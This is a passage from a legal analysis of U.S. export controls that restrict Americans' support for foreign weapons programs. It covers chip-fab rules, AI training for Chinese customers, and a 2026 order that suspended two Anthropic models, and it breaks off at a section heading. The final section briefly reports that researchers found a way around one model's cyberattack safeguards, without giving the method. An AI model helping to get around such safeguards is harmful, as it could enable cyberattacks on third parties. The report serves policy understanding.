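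Criminal penalties require a willful violation, and section 4819 of the Act caps them at a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The fixed civil maximum is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on data centers, but a civil penalty of twice the value of a large contract would be substantial, and executives could face prison.

### The July 2024 proposals

On July 29, 2024, BIS first proposed to use the broader power over foreign military, security and intelligence services that Congress had granted in December 2022. It published two proposed rules that day, and State published a companion rule on defense services (Thompson Hine, *Commerce and State Departments Issue Proposed Rules Addressing Restrictions on U.S. Persons*, 2024). One of the BIS proposals dealt with foreign security services, which BIS expected to include national police.

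The other, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have replaced the prohibition on supporting military intelligence with three broader ones:

- **Military end users:** the armed forces of Macau and of countries under a U.S. arms embargo (Country Group D:5), as well as mercenaries and paramilitary groups that do similar work.
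- **Military production:** work with foreign defense contractors and other manufacturers, such as helping an electronics company develop chips that a listed country's armed forces have ordered.
- **Intelligence end users:** government intelligence bodies in 45 countries, whether military or civilian, and private organizations that perform intelligence functions for them.

BIS's examples of controlled support include ordinary work. A U.S. person might have needed a license to make basic repairs to a foreign army's equipment or to provide general IT services to a foreign intelligence agency. But BIS did not propose to regulate Americans who fight in foreign armies, noting that other agencies' rules or criminal laws might apply to them.

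BIS also proposed to narrow the definition of support. The proposal would have excluded purely administrative services, some work for the U.S. government, and activities the State Department already controls. It would also have excluded the routine business of shipping lines and other common carriers, but only for the three new prohibitions.

For researchers, the most important exclusion was for material outside the EAR, such as published information, university course teaching and the results of fundamental research. BIS called this its "longstanding policy" and said it was only making the policy explicit. However, the current text explicitly excludes such material only from the provisions on Chinese chip factories. A researcher accused of supporting a weapons program under paragraph (b) could cite BIS's statement of its policy, but the regulation contains no equally clear sentence to cite.

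BIS had not adopted the proposed changes to section 744.6 by mid-August 2026. The section still covered only military intelligence, and BIS had last amended it in January 2025. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave the number 744.24, which the 2024 proposal had set aside for intelligence end users, to an unrelated control on overseas data centers. This suggests that BIS was not about to adopt the proposal as written, though BIS could easily renumber it and may not have abandoned it.

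Congress's 2022 amendment has therefore not changed what section 744.6 requires. An American who works for a foreign civilian spy agency or police force may need permission from State or Treasury, but the section does not require a BIS license merely because of who the employer is. BIS cannot impose that requirement by letter under paragraph (c)(1) either, because the letter must concern one of the five existing prohibitions.

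Even adopting the 2024 text now would not cover the United Arab Emirates, whose recruitment of American intelligence veterans as hackers led to the amendment. The Emirates were among the 45 countries covered in 2024 because BIS selected countries by their membership in Groups D and E, but they have since left Group D.

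## The 2022 restrictions on Americans working with Chinese chip factories

BIS's most ambitious use of the U.S.-persons control came in October 2022, when it required all U.S. persons to get a license before helping to equip China's most advanced chip factories. It reasoned that chips from these factories could help China design nuclear weapons and missiles. The requirement applied even to people who did not know that a factory's chips might contribute to a weapon.

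### The gap BIS wanted to close

A chip factory, or fab, uses specialized machines to build circuits on silicon wafers. BIS could already require a license to send an American machine to a fab in China. But some of the best machines come from foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, and a foreign-made machine with little American content or technology may not be subject to the EAR. If it wasn't, BIS could not use an item control to stop a company from shipping it from the Netherlands to Wuhan.

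The machines also need people to support them. Manufacturers often send employees to customers' factories to fine-tune the process, according to *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, an October 2022 Bloomberg report on TTNews. Some of the people supporting foreign machines were Americans, and other Americans helped run Chinese chip companies. BIS had jurisdiction over these Americans even where it had none over the machines.

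The existing U.S.-persons control did not help much, because it generally applied only to people who knew they were supporting a prohibited use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, makes it harder to tell which products are for weapons. An American who installs an etching machine may believe that the factory makes phone chips. BIS therefore used its power to give notice of activities that "could involve" support for prohibited uses, whatever the person knows.

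### What the rule covered

BIS released the rule on October 7, and its provisions on U.S. persons took effect on October 12, a day before the rule appeared in the Federal Register (87 FR 62186). The new paragraph (c)(2) of section 744.6 was in effect an is-informed letter to all U.S. persons, wherever they were.

The paragraph listed nine activities, combining three kinds of conduct (shipping or otherwise transferring an item, facilitating the transfer, and servicing the item) with three kinds of item. It applied only to items *not* subject to the EAR, because other parts of the rule dealt with items that were.

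| Item | Place in China | What the U.S. person had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Any item | A fab that makes advanced chips | That the fab would use the item to develop or produce chips |
| Chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology described in the Commerce Control List | Any fab, if the person did not know whether it made advanced chips | That the fab would use the item to develop or produce chips |
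| Certain advanced chipmaking equipment (entry 3B090), with its software and technology | Anywhere | Nothing about the end use or end user |

A fab counted as advanced if it made any of these chips:

- logic chips, which do calculations, with three-dimensional ("non-planar") transistors or a production process of 16/14 nanometers or less
- NAND chips, which store data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more
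- DRAM chips, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the features are packed) of 18 nanometers or less.

BIS treated each building as a separate fab. An American therefore needed a license to service an old production line if an advanced line ran in the same building, but not if the advanced line was in the building next door.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications, except those for fabs in China belonging to companies headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which it would decide case by case. These groups consist mostly of U.S. allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS invited comments only after the rule took effect, relying on the Act's exemption from the usual rulemaking procedure.

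BIS estimated that the first of the nine activities would add five applications a year, out of about 1,700 for the whole rule. It gave no separate figure for the other eight.

### From chips to weapons

BIS stated in the notice that the listed activities could involve support for the "weapons of mass destruction-related end uses" in paragraph (b). It also mentioned Chinese intelligence gathering in the preamble, but did not base the notice on the separate prohibition on supporting military intelligence. The notice therefore stayed within the categories for which section 4813(e) of the Act clearly allows such a notice. But BIS then had to connect an American's repair of a machine to a nuclear weapon or a missile, which it did in a four-step argument.

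The Bureau of Industry and Security mostly took for granted that help with equipment enables China to make advanced chips. This is reasonable, since a fab cannot produce much with machines that it can't install or repair. But the bureau gave no figures on how much Chinese fabs depended on Americans, and stopping an American engineer would make little difference if a Dutch engineer could do the same repair.

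The second step, that advanced chips make better computers, is technically well supported. Chips with smaller features run faster, use less energy per calculation and store more data. BIS also cited its own August 2022 finding that "gate-all-around" transistors allow chips to run 50 percent faster than an older technology and are inherently resistant to radiation. That finding concerned the next generation of chips, but the rule also covered an earlier three-dimensional design called FinFET, so the 50 percent figure does not apply to many of the chips covered.

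BIS then argued that better computers help to design weapons, because modeling a nuclear explosion or simulating a missile takes a lot of computing power. It had specific examples from 2015, when it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities." This is fairly strong evidence that Chinese weapons designers want supercomputers, but weaker evidence about Chinese fabs, since the university had used American parts.

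BIS offered the least evidence for the last step, that chips from China's commercial fabs reach the weapons programs. It relied on military-civil fusion and stated, without details, that China was producing advanced chips for weapons systems. It also cited a U.S. intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but that assessment is not evidence of where China's weapons designers get their chips.

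BIS came closest to giving a direct example with Phytium, a chip developer that it had put on the Entity List in April 2021 along with six other Chinese organizations. BIS said the seven supported China's military, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs. Because of the "and/or", the listing does not establish that Phytium itself contributed to a nuclear weapon or missile. Phytium also developed chips rather than running one of the fabs that the notice covered.

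Together, these steps make it plausible that servicing an advanced Chinese fab could help a weapons program. They do not prove that servicing any particular fab did so, but the "could involve" standard does not require such proof.

Concerns about AI figured heavily in the policy behind the rule but played only a small part in this legal argument. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gave China's efforts in AI as the clearest illustration of the government's concerns. She said AI could make military planning faster and more accurate and could support surveillance and disinformation. None of those uses is on the list of weapons in paragraph (b). BIS did not argue that developing AI is itself support for nuclear weapons or missiles, and Kendler said the controls did not depend on any definition of AI.

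### How companies responded

Companies withdrew staff within days, before they knew exactly what the rule covered. ASML told its U.S. employees by email not to service, ship to or support any customers in China until further notice, according to investingLive's *Chip gear-maker ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers* (2022). The instruction applied to American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States, which closely matches the EAR's definition of a U.S. person. Pan, Cao and Qu, reporting for the South China Morning Post, wrote that Lam Research, an American equipment maker, was also pulling American engineers out of its China operations.

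Lam, Applied Materials and KLA withdrew, or prepared to withdraw, employees from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips. TTNews noted that the reason was not entirely clear. Commerce had also just put YMTC on its "unverified list", which restricts a company's access to American technology, and the suppliers may have been responding to that.

The financial figures from that month are also hard to attribute to any one rule, because they reflect the whole package of controls, including the new limits on American chips and machines. Whalen reported in *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite* that Applied Materials expected to lose roughly $400 million in sales in one quarter. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that ASML expected an indirect effect of around 5 percent of its order backlog. Shares in SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker,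 fell 9.3 percent over three days.

The effect on Chinese companies' own staff is easier to connect to the U.S.-persons control. YMTC asked its American employees in core technical jobs to leave, according to Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), which cited a Financial Times report of October 24. It was unclear how many would go. A senior YMTC engineer said some of the Americans had been key to the company's breakthroughs in NAND memory, according to Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*. YMTC's longtime chief executive, Simon Yang, who reportedly held a U.S. passport, had stepped down from that job before the government announced the rule, according to Asia Financial.

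Naura, a leading Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American engineers to suspend work, according to *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work* (Tom's Hardware). But its competitor AMEC, whose founder is a naturalized U.S. citizen, said its business was operating as normal, according to *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’* (South China Morning Post).

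The rule put few people at risk, but many of them held senior positions. Jeong's *What about US export controls* reports that the Wall Street Journal found 43 Americans in senior executive posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, most of them chief executives, vice presidents or similar. Fortune (2022) cited a Nikkei Asia estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals, some of whom might have to choose between their citizenship and their job. Section 744.6 already covered Americans who supported Chinese missile programs or military intelligence, so Fortune was not quite right to call the rule the first export control on China to extend to people. But few engineers at commercial chip companies would have thought that section 744.6 applied to them.

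There is little evidence that the restrictions had a lasting effect on production. TrendForce warned in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (November 2022) that tighter sanctions might cause YMTC's attempt to catch up with its competitors to fail, but this was a forecast made weeks after the rule. According to the think tank CSIS, SMIC later made the main processor for Huawei's Mate60 Pro, a 5G phone released in 2023. The controls therefore did not stop SMIC from making a sophisticated chip, although with American help it might have made more of them or made them more cheaply. BIS restricted machines, parts and people at the same time, so the effect of losing the people is hard to isolate.

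### The FAQs and later exclusions

On October 28, 2022, three weeks after releasing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) that the rule covered much less than many companies had feared. Paragraph (c)(2) applied to people who authorized a covered shipment or transfer, carried out the delivery, or serviced the item. It did not apply to administrative or clerical work, such as arranging for shipment or preparing financial documents, or to people who merely carried out someone else's decision. It also excluded development or production work not directly connected to supplying or servicing particular items for an advanced fab.

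Suppose three Americans worked at an advanced Chinese fab that was buying a Japanese machine not subject to the EAR. The executive who approved the shipment would have needed a license. The clerk who booked the freight would not, and neither would a circuit designer who had nothing to do with equipment. The rule was therefore much narrower than the ban on employing American citizens without a license that some news reports had described.

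The explanation came too late for some YMTC employees, who had already left. In 2023, BIS expressed regret that companies may have stopped activities the October 2022 rule did not restrict.

The exclusions in the FAQs did not protect a person if there was evidence that she knew of a violation. They also applied only to paragraph (c)(2), so a clerk who knowingly arranges a shipment for a foreign missile program still falls under the ordinary prohibitions in paragraph (b).

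The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the control to Macau in January 2023, as its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explain, and revised it more thoroughly that October. The agency's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which mostly took effect on November 17, reduced the nine activities to three paragraphs, one for each kind of item. It also extended the control from China and Macau to every country in Group D:5.

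The original reasoning does not support the wider geographic scope very well. Group D:5 includes Afghanistan and Libya, while nearly all of BIS's evidence was about China. BIS explained the expansion partly as a way to see more clearly where chipmaking equipment was going. That is a sensible aim for an export control, but it has little bearing on support for weapons.

The most important change in 2023 was an exclusion for individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, unless a company based in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the employer. Paragraph (c)(2) no longer required an American engineer at ASML to get a license to service a Dutch machine at an advanced Chinese fab. She would still need one to do the same repair as an employee of the fab. Whether a freelancer needs a license depends on which company she is working for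 at the time.

BIS did not want to discourage allied companies from employing Americans, and it said allied governments already had suitable controls or might adopt them. But the exclusion removed much of what the rule had seemed to achieve. Foreign equipment makers could again send their American staff to China, so the control applied mainly to Americans working for Chinese companies. It also still covered U.S. companies, because the exclusion is only for individuals.

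BIS has since closed part of the original gap by expanding its jurisdiction over machines. The 2023 rule made certain foreign lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, subject to the EAR if they contained any American content and were going to an advanced fab. This did not apply if the country that first exported the machine had its own control on it.

Other exclusions cover assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's level of technology, and some servicing at fabs that make only older chips. BIS also said that if executives claimed not to know of a prohibited transaction, it would consider what they knew or should have known. It added that a company that kept information from them to avoid the license requirement might itself violate the EAR.

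By August 2026, according to the eCFR, section 744.6 contained most of the guidance from the FAQs. The covered activities were in paragraph (c)(3) and the clerical exclusion was in paragraph (d)(1). The first two paragraphs of the notice covered only fabs whose owner or ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, so they no longer applied to a South Korean company's fab in China. The section also excluded U.S. law enforcement and intelligence operations from paragraph (c)(2).

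### A lawful use or a stretch?

It is not clear whether BIS has penalized anyone under paragraph (c)(2), or whether anyone has challenged the paragraph in a U.S. court. China filed a complaint about the October 2022 controls with the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but that process does not decide whether BIS had authority under U.S. law. The industry's quick reaction made a test case less likely, because engineers who resigned within weeks had no penalty to contest.

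The first argument for the rule is that the Act sets a low threshold, "may support," so BIS does not have to trace a chip from the fab to the weapon. A notice is also most useful when a foreign government hides what its factories are doing, because an American engineer usually can't find out but an intelligence agency sometimes can. If BIS could notify the engineer only after she knew of the weapon, its power to do so would add little to the ordinary prohibition.

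BIS can also point out that it limited the restrictions to the most advanced chips and that its FAQs excluded most fab employees. The notice was aimed at China, whose nuclear weapons and missile programs were already covered by paragraph (b). These choices fit the Act's stated policy of limiting contributions to another country's military potential.

Critics can point to the word "specific" in section 4812, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identified no particular weapon and did not name the fabs the notice covered. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of those fabs. BIS replied that it also preferred to name organizations on the Entity List where possible, but that no such list would be complete and companies would still have to do their own checks.

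The reasoning could also extend well beyond chips. Most advanced chips go into ordinary products, and a weapons laboratory also needs electricity, steel and mathematicians. If such an indirect contribution to weapons is enough to require a license, an American who repairs a Chinese power station could need one too. BIS could answer that advanced computing is unusually important for modeling nuclear explosions and that few countries can supply the equipment to make the chips. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on BIS's judgment about importance rather than on anything in the Act.

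The argument is weaker for memory than for logic chips. One commenter said that NAND memory is so widely available that there was no security reason to restrict sales of equipment to make it. BIS answered that its threshold of 128 layers separated easily available memory from the kind that raised concern. It did not explain why a missile designer couldn't use a larger number of 96-layer chips instead of 128-layer ones.

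The third row of the table, which covered certain equipment "regardless of end use or end user", is the hardest to defend. An American needed a license to service such a machine even if she could prove that it made only parts for washing machines. BIS might reply that a fab can change what it makes after she leaves, but that would base the control on the machine's capability instead of any connection with a weapons program. The notice would then resemble an item control on machines that BIS could not otherwise regulate. BIS later excluded servicing from this provision unless it takes place at an advanced fab, but it did not exclude shipping.

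Another commenter observed that no U.S. ally had told its citizens that supporting advanced chip production in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. BIS did not dispute this and responded by describing the new exclusion for employees of American and allied companies. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the concern about weapons, because the chips are equally useful to a weapons designer whether the engineer who serviced the machine works for ASML or for the fab. BIS can reasonably say that it trusts allied governments to control their own companies, but that is a diplomatic and administrative reason for the exclusion rather than one based on weapons risk.

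Officials also described an aim well beyond weapons of mass destruction. Kendler cited the national security adviser's view that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The Act allows controls for broader security purposes, and an agency may have several reasons for a rule. But the power to notify U.S. persons covers only listed weapons and projects, so keeping a technological lead could not justify this notice on its own.

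The rule seems defensible for advanced logic chips, because BIS could connect computing power to nuclear weapons design and the Act requires only that an activity "may support" such work. It is harder to defend for memory chips, for D:5 countries with no known advanced fabs, and for equipment whose end use is harmless.

The rule shows that BIS is willing to treat work on a general-purpose technology as possible support for a weapon, even when the work is several steps removed from the weapon, and to do so through a single notice to the whole public. The rule also covered conduct inside the United States. For example, a manager in California needed a license to approve a shipment from Japan to an advanced fab in Shanghai.

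The restrictions at first covered only work with fabs in China, and later also those in Macau and other D:5 countries. The weapons that concerned BIS were China's. The notice also applied only to items not subject to the EAR, so it excluded nearly everything located in the United States. BIS therefore did not have to decide whether work with no foreign recipient could involve support for a weapon.

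## AI training done for customers in China and other embargoed countries

An item control can stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip, but the company can still use one over the internet to train a model. It sends data and code to a cloud company in Virginia or Malaysia, which runs the training on chips that stay in its own data center, then sends back the finished weights.

BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore give customers remote access to chips that nobody could have shipped to their countries without a license. But the U.S.-persons control also covers services, so an American cloud company still couldn't knowingly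 run simulations for a listed missile program.

BIS returned to the question in October 2023, when it revised its chip controls to close loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). It asked the public how it should deal with cloud companies whose customers rent chips to train large AI models. Comments on the revised rules were due by December 18 (Thompson Hine, 2023). The request imposed no duties, so cloud companies could continue to serve Chinese customers.

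### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule (90 FR 4544). The rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on which of three tiers a country was in. BIS also added entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights.

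BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to prepare for most of the rule's requirements, because these were new, global, and applied to a fast-changing industry. On May 13, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would eventually replace it. Critics had argued that the rule would weaken American companies abroad and leave an opening for foreign competitors, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025).

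The unenforced rule stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, and removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing, and it kept the worldwide scope of a rule that makes certain foreign-made chips subject to the EAR.

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was an item control, so even if BIS had enforced it, it would not have stopped an American developer from training a model in the United States and keeping it there.

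### The May 2025 policy statement

On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a two-page policy statement that applied the U.S.-persons control to AI training. BIS (2025) determined that letting customers train AI models on advanced chips could help weapons programs and military-intelligence bodies in Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. When BIS restricted work with Chinese chip factories in 2022, it did not argue that helping to develop AI could itself be support for a weapon.

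A footnote describes training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. BIS set no minimum model size or computing power. The description covers a months-long training run for a frontier model and probably also fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It does not cover running a finished model, but a person who knowingly runs one for a listed weapons program could still need a license under section 744.6 itself.

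BIS gave three examples of activities that may require a license. Two involve chips or servers that are subject to the EAR. In the first, a company ships them to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. In the second, a foreign provider starts using chips it already has to train models for such a customer, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer.

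In the third example, a U.S. person may need a license to provide support, or to perform "any contract, service, or employment", if they know that it will be used for such training or may assist it. The requirement could apply to an engineer who restarts a crashed training run, a contractor who labels the data, or a bank that finances the data center.

BIS did not specify whose chips must be used for the training in its third example. The statement's title and finding suggest that it meant chips subject to the EAR, but the wording would also fit an American who helps a laboratory in Beijing train a model on Chinese chips. According to Morrison Foerster, other BIS guidance issued that day presumed that the most advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, were designed or made in violation of the EAR. Using those chips without BIS's permission could be a separate violation.

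### A Chinese customer is not enough

The sentence introducing all three examples also requires the person to have knowledge that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a model for a customer headquartered in Shanghai therefore does not by itself require a license.

Law firms describe the relation between the two conditions somewhat differently. Morrison Foerster treats them as successive steps. A U.S. person first asks whether the training is for a customer in a D:5 country. If it is, that is a red flag, and she must look further and take the flag into account when deciding whether she has knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. The firm warns that BIS could bring an enforcement action for ignoring the flag alone.

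WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) also includes the second condition, about end use, when it introduces the examples. But in its closing advice, the firm attributes the risk to services that may assist training for parties in China or other countries of concern, and does not repeat that condition. A reader of that passage alone might conclude that all such work needs a license.

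Morrison Foerster's reading fits the text better. It is also consistent with section 744.6, which does not generally prohibit helping Chinese companies. A policy statement cannot add such a prohibition.

The red flag still matters in practice. Suppose a Chinese supermarket chain asks an American cloud company to train a model that predicts demand for vegetables. If the company checks who owns the chain, asks what the model is for, and gets credible answers, it can do the work without a license. A customer that won't explain its model and shares an address with a military institute on the Entity List is much riskier. If the company goes ahead without asking more questions, BIS can argue that it consciously disregarded the facts, and the policy statement warns exporters not to "self-blind".

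The statement requires knowledge that the model *will* be used for a listed purpose, while section 744.6 requires only knowledge that a service *may* assist or benefit such a purpose. A cloud company that relied only on the statement could therefore underestimate its duties.

The other difference is that BIS's finding covers military-intelligence uses in all D:5 countries, while section 744.6 (eCFR text of August 2026) prohibits support for the military intelligence of only ten countries. Libya is in Group D:5 but is not one of the ten, so an American who trains a model for Libyan military intelligence does not violate that prohibition, though she may need permission from another department.

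### What a policy statement can do

Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale point out that the statement is not a regulation. BIS can punish a company for violating the EAR but not for disregarding the statement. BIS says only that the activities "may trigger" a license requirement.

WilmerHale nevertheless says that the guidance BIS issued that day gives exporters "knowledge". This is true in the limited sense that a cloud company can no longer plausibly claim it was unaware that training a model might help a weapons program. But a general finding about what training could enable is weak evidence of what a particular customer intends, and BIS would still need facts about that customer.

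The statement could also affect penalties. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said in its accompanying guidance that it may treat red flags and a lack of due diligence as aggravating factors. BIS also said it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support the listed uses, even if the companies have not violated the EAR.

BIS could have gone further by issuing a notice under section 744.6(c), as it did for chip factories in 2022. But the policy statement kept the knowledge requirement, amended no regulation and named no company, so it is hard to read as a notice to all U.S. persons. BIS could still notify an individual cloud company by letter that training for a certain customer "could involve" listed support. The company would then need a license even if it believed the customer was harmless.

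### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a binding rule on cloud computing about three years after its request for comment. The interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), which also rescinded the Diffusion Rule, took effect on November 19, 2026. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and that it was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip controls.

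The new section 744.24 requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips and servers, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

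Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips, far fewer than the thousands used in a frontier training run. BIS also adds together the computing power of data centers that share resources and work as a unit, so a provider cannot avoid the rule simply by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them.

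The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts to provide significant computing power to a Chinese company, that change is an in-country transfer and needs a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue, or they "face future export restrictions." BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier projects of this kind. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable."

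Section 744.24 has no condition about weapons. Where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets are enough to trigger the license requirement, a trigger that the 2025 policy statement lacked. A Malaysian data center may therefore need a license to train a harmless translation model for a Chinese publisher if the publisher gets enough computing power. BIS could write the rule this way because the Act's power over items is not limited to the six categories that limit its power over U.S. persons' activities. BIS's reasons for the rule are also broader, and include conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation as well as weapons of mass destruction.

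But because BIS used an item control, the rule generally doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. A license requirement arises only when someone exports or reexports a chip, or transfers one within a foreign country. An American cloud company does none of these things if it rents chips it already has in Virginia to a Chinese customer. BIS refers at one point to data centers "wherever located", but its summary describes the restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would address remote access directly.

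The rule does not appear to change the U.S.-persons control. It amends part 744, which contains section 744.6, but neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions new restrictions on U.S. persons' activities. For training inside the United States, a cloud company therefore still has to check under section 744.6 what the model is for.

### One training run for three customers

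Suppose an American cloud company has 5,000 H100s in Virginia. Its engineers spend two months training a model that predicts how molecules affect the human body. The model could help find new medicines, but someone could also use it to look for poisons. The work in Virginia is the same in all three versions of this example, and no other department regulates it.

| Who the model is for | License under section 744.6 for ordinary drug research? | Facts that would require a license |
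|---|---|---|
| A drug company headquartered in Shanghai | No, but the customer is a red flag | The cloud company knows that its work may assist a Chinese weapons program or military-intelligence body, or BIS sends it a letter |
| A drug company headquartered in Paris | No | The cloud company knows that its work may assist a chemical or biological weapons program anywhere abroad, or another listed end use or end user, or BIS sends it a letter |
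| The cloud company itself | No | No customer can supply these facts, so a requirement would have to come from the company's own use of the model |

The cloud company has to investigate the Shanghai customer because of the policy statement's red flag. If it finds an ordinary business that wants to develop heart drugs, it can train the model without a license. If an engineer then learns that the customer has promised the model to a military laboratory that studies nerve agents, the company must stop and apply for a license. The company's new knowledge of the end use triggers this requirement, even though the chips are still in Virginia and the computation is the same.

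Sending the finished weights to Shanghai is a separate step and counts as an export. Now that entry 4E091 is gone, no control specifically covers model weights, but the EAR's end-use rules can apply even to items that match no entry. If the company instead trained the model on 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, the computing power would be more than six times the threshold in section 744.24, and the company would need a license even if the model were for developing heart drugs.

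The policy statement does not cover the Paris customer unless the customer is acting for someone in a D:5 country or Macau. A French subsidiary that orders a model for its Chinese parent could be covered by the words "on behalf of". Otherwise, there is no such red flag, but section 744.6 still applies. Its prohibition on supporting chemical and biological weapons is worldwide, so the cloud company would need a license if it knew the French company wanted to design a nerve agent.

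For some weapons, whether section 744.6 covers a program depends on the customer's country. France is exempt from the section's nuclear prohibition and is not in the country groups named in its missile prohibition. Section 744.6 therefore would not require a license to train a model for France's own nuclear missiles, although the Energy or State Department might require one.

When the company trains the model for itself, it has no customer whose headquarters or plans it could investigate, and there is no export because it sends the weights to nobody. Neither condition in the policy statement is met, since there is no party in a D:5 country and ordinary drug research involves no weapons or military-intelligence use. If the company had already agreed to deliver the model to the Shanghai customer, it would be training on that customer's behalf, and the first version would apply. Without such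 an agreement, BIS would have to show that the company's own plans for the model involved a listed end use. To require a license by letter, BIS would only have to show that those plans could involve one.

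## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a license to provide its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to foreign persons. Within hours, the company shut both models down for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), describes this as the first time the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter did not restrict training, but it is the clearest example so far of Commerce using the Act against an American developer's own model.

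### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work.

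The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's protections. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

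The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models available.

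More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so on paper Anthropic's foreign employees still could not work with it without a license, even though it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

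On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending a standoff that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts at 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, lists other conditions of the model's return, including that Anthropic coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

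### The two powers Lutnick cited

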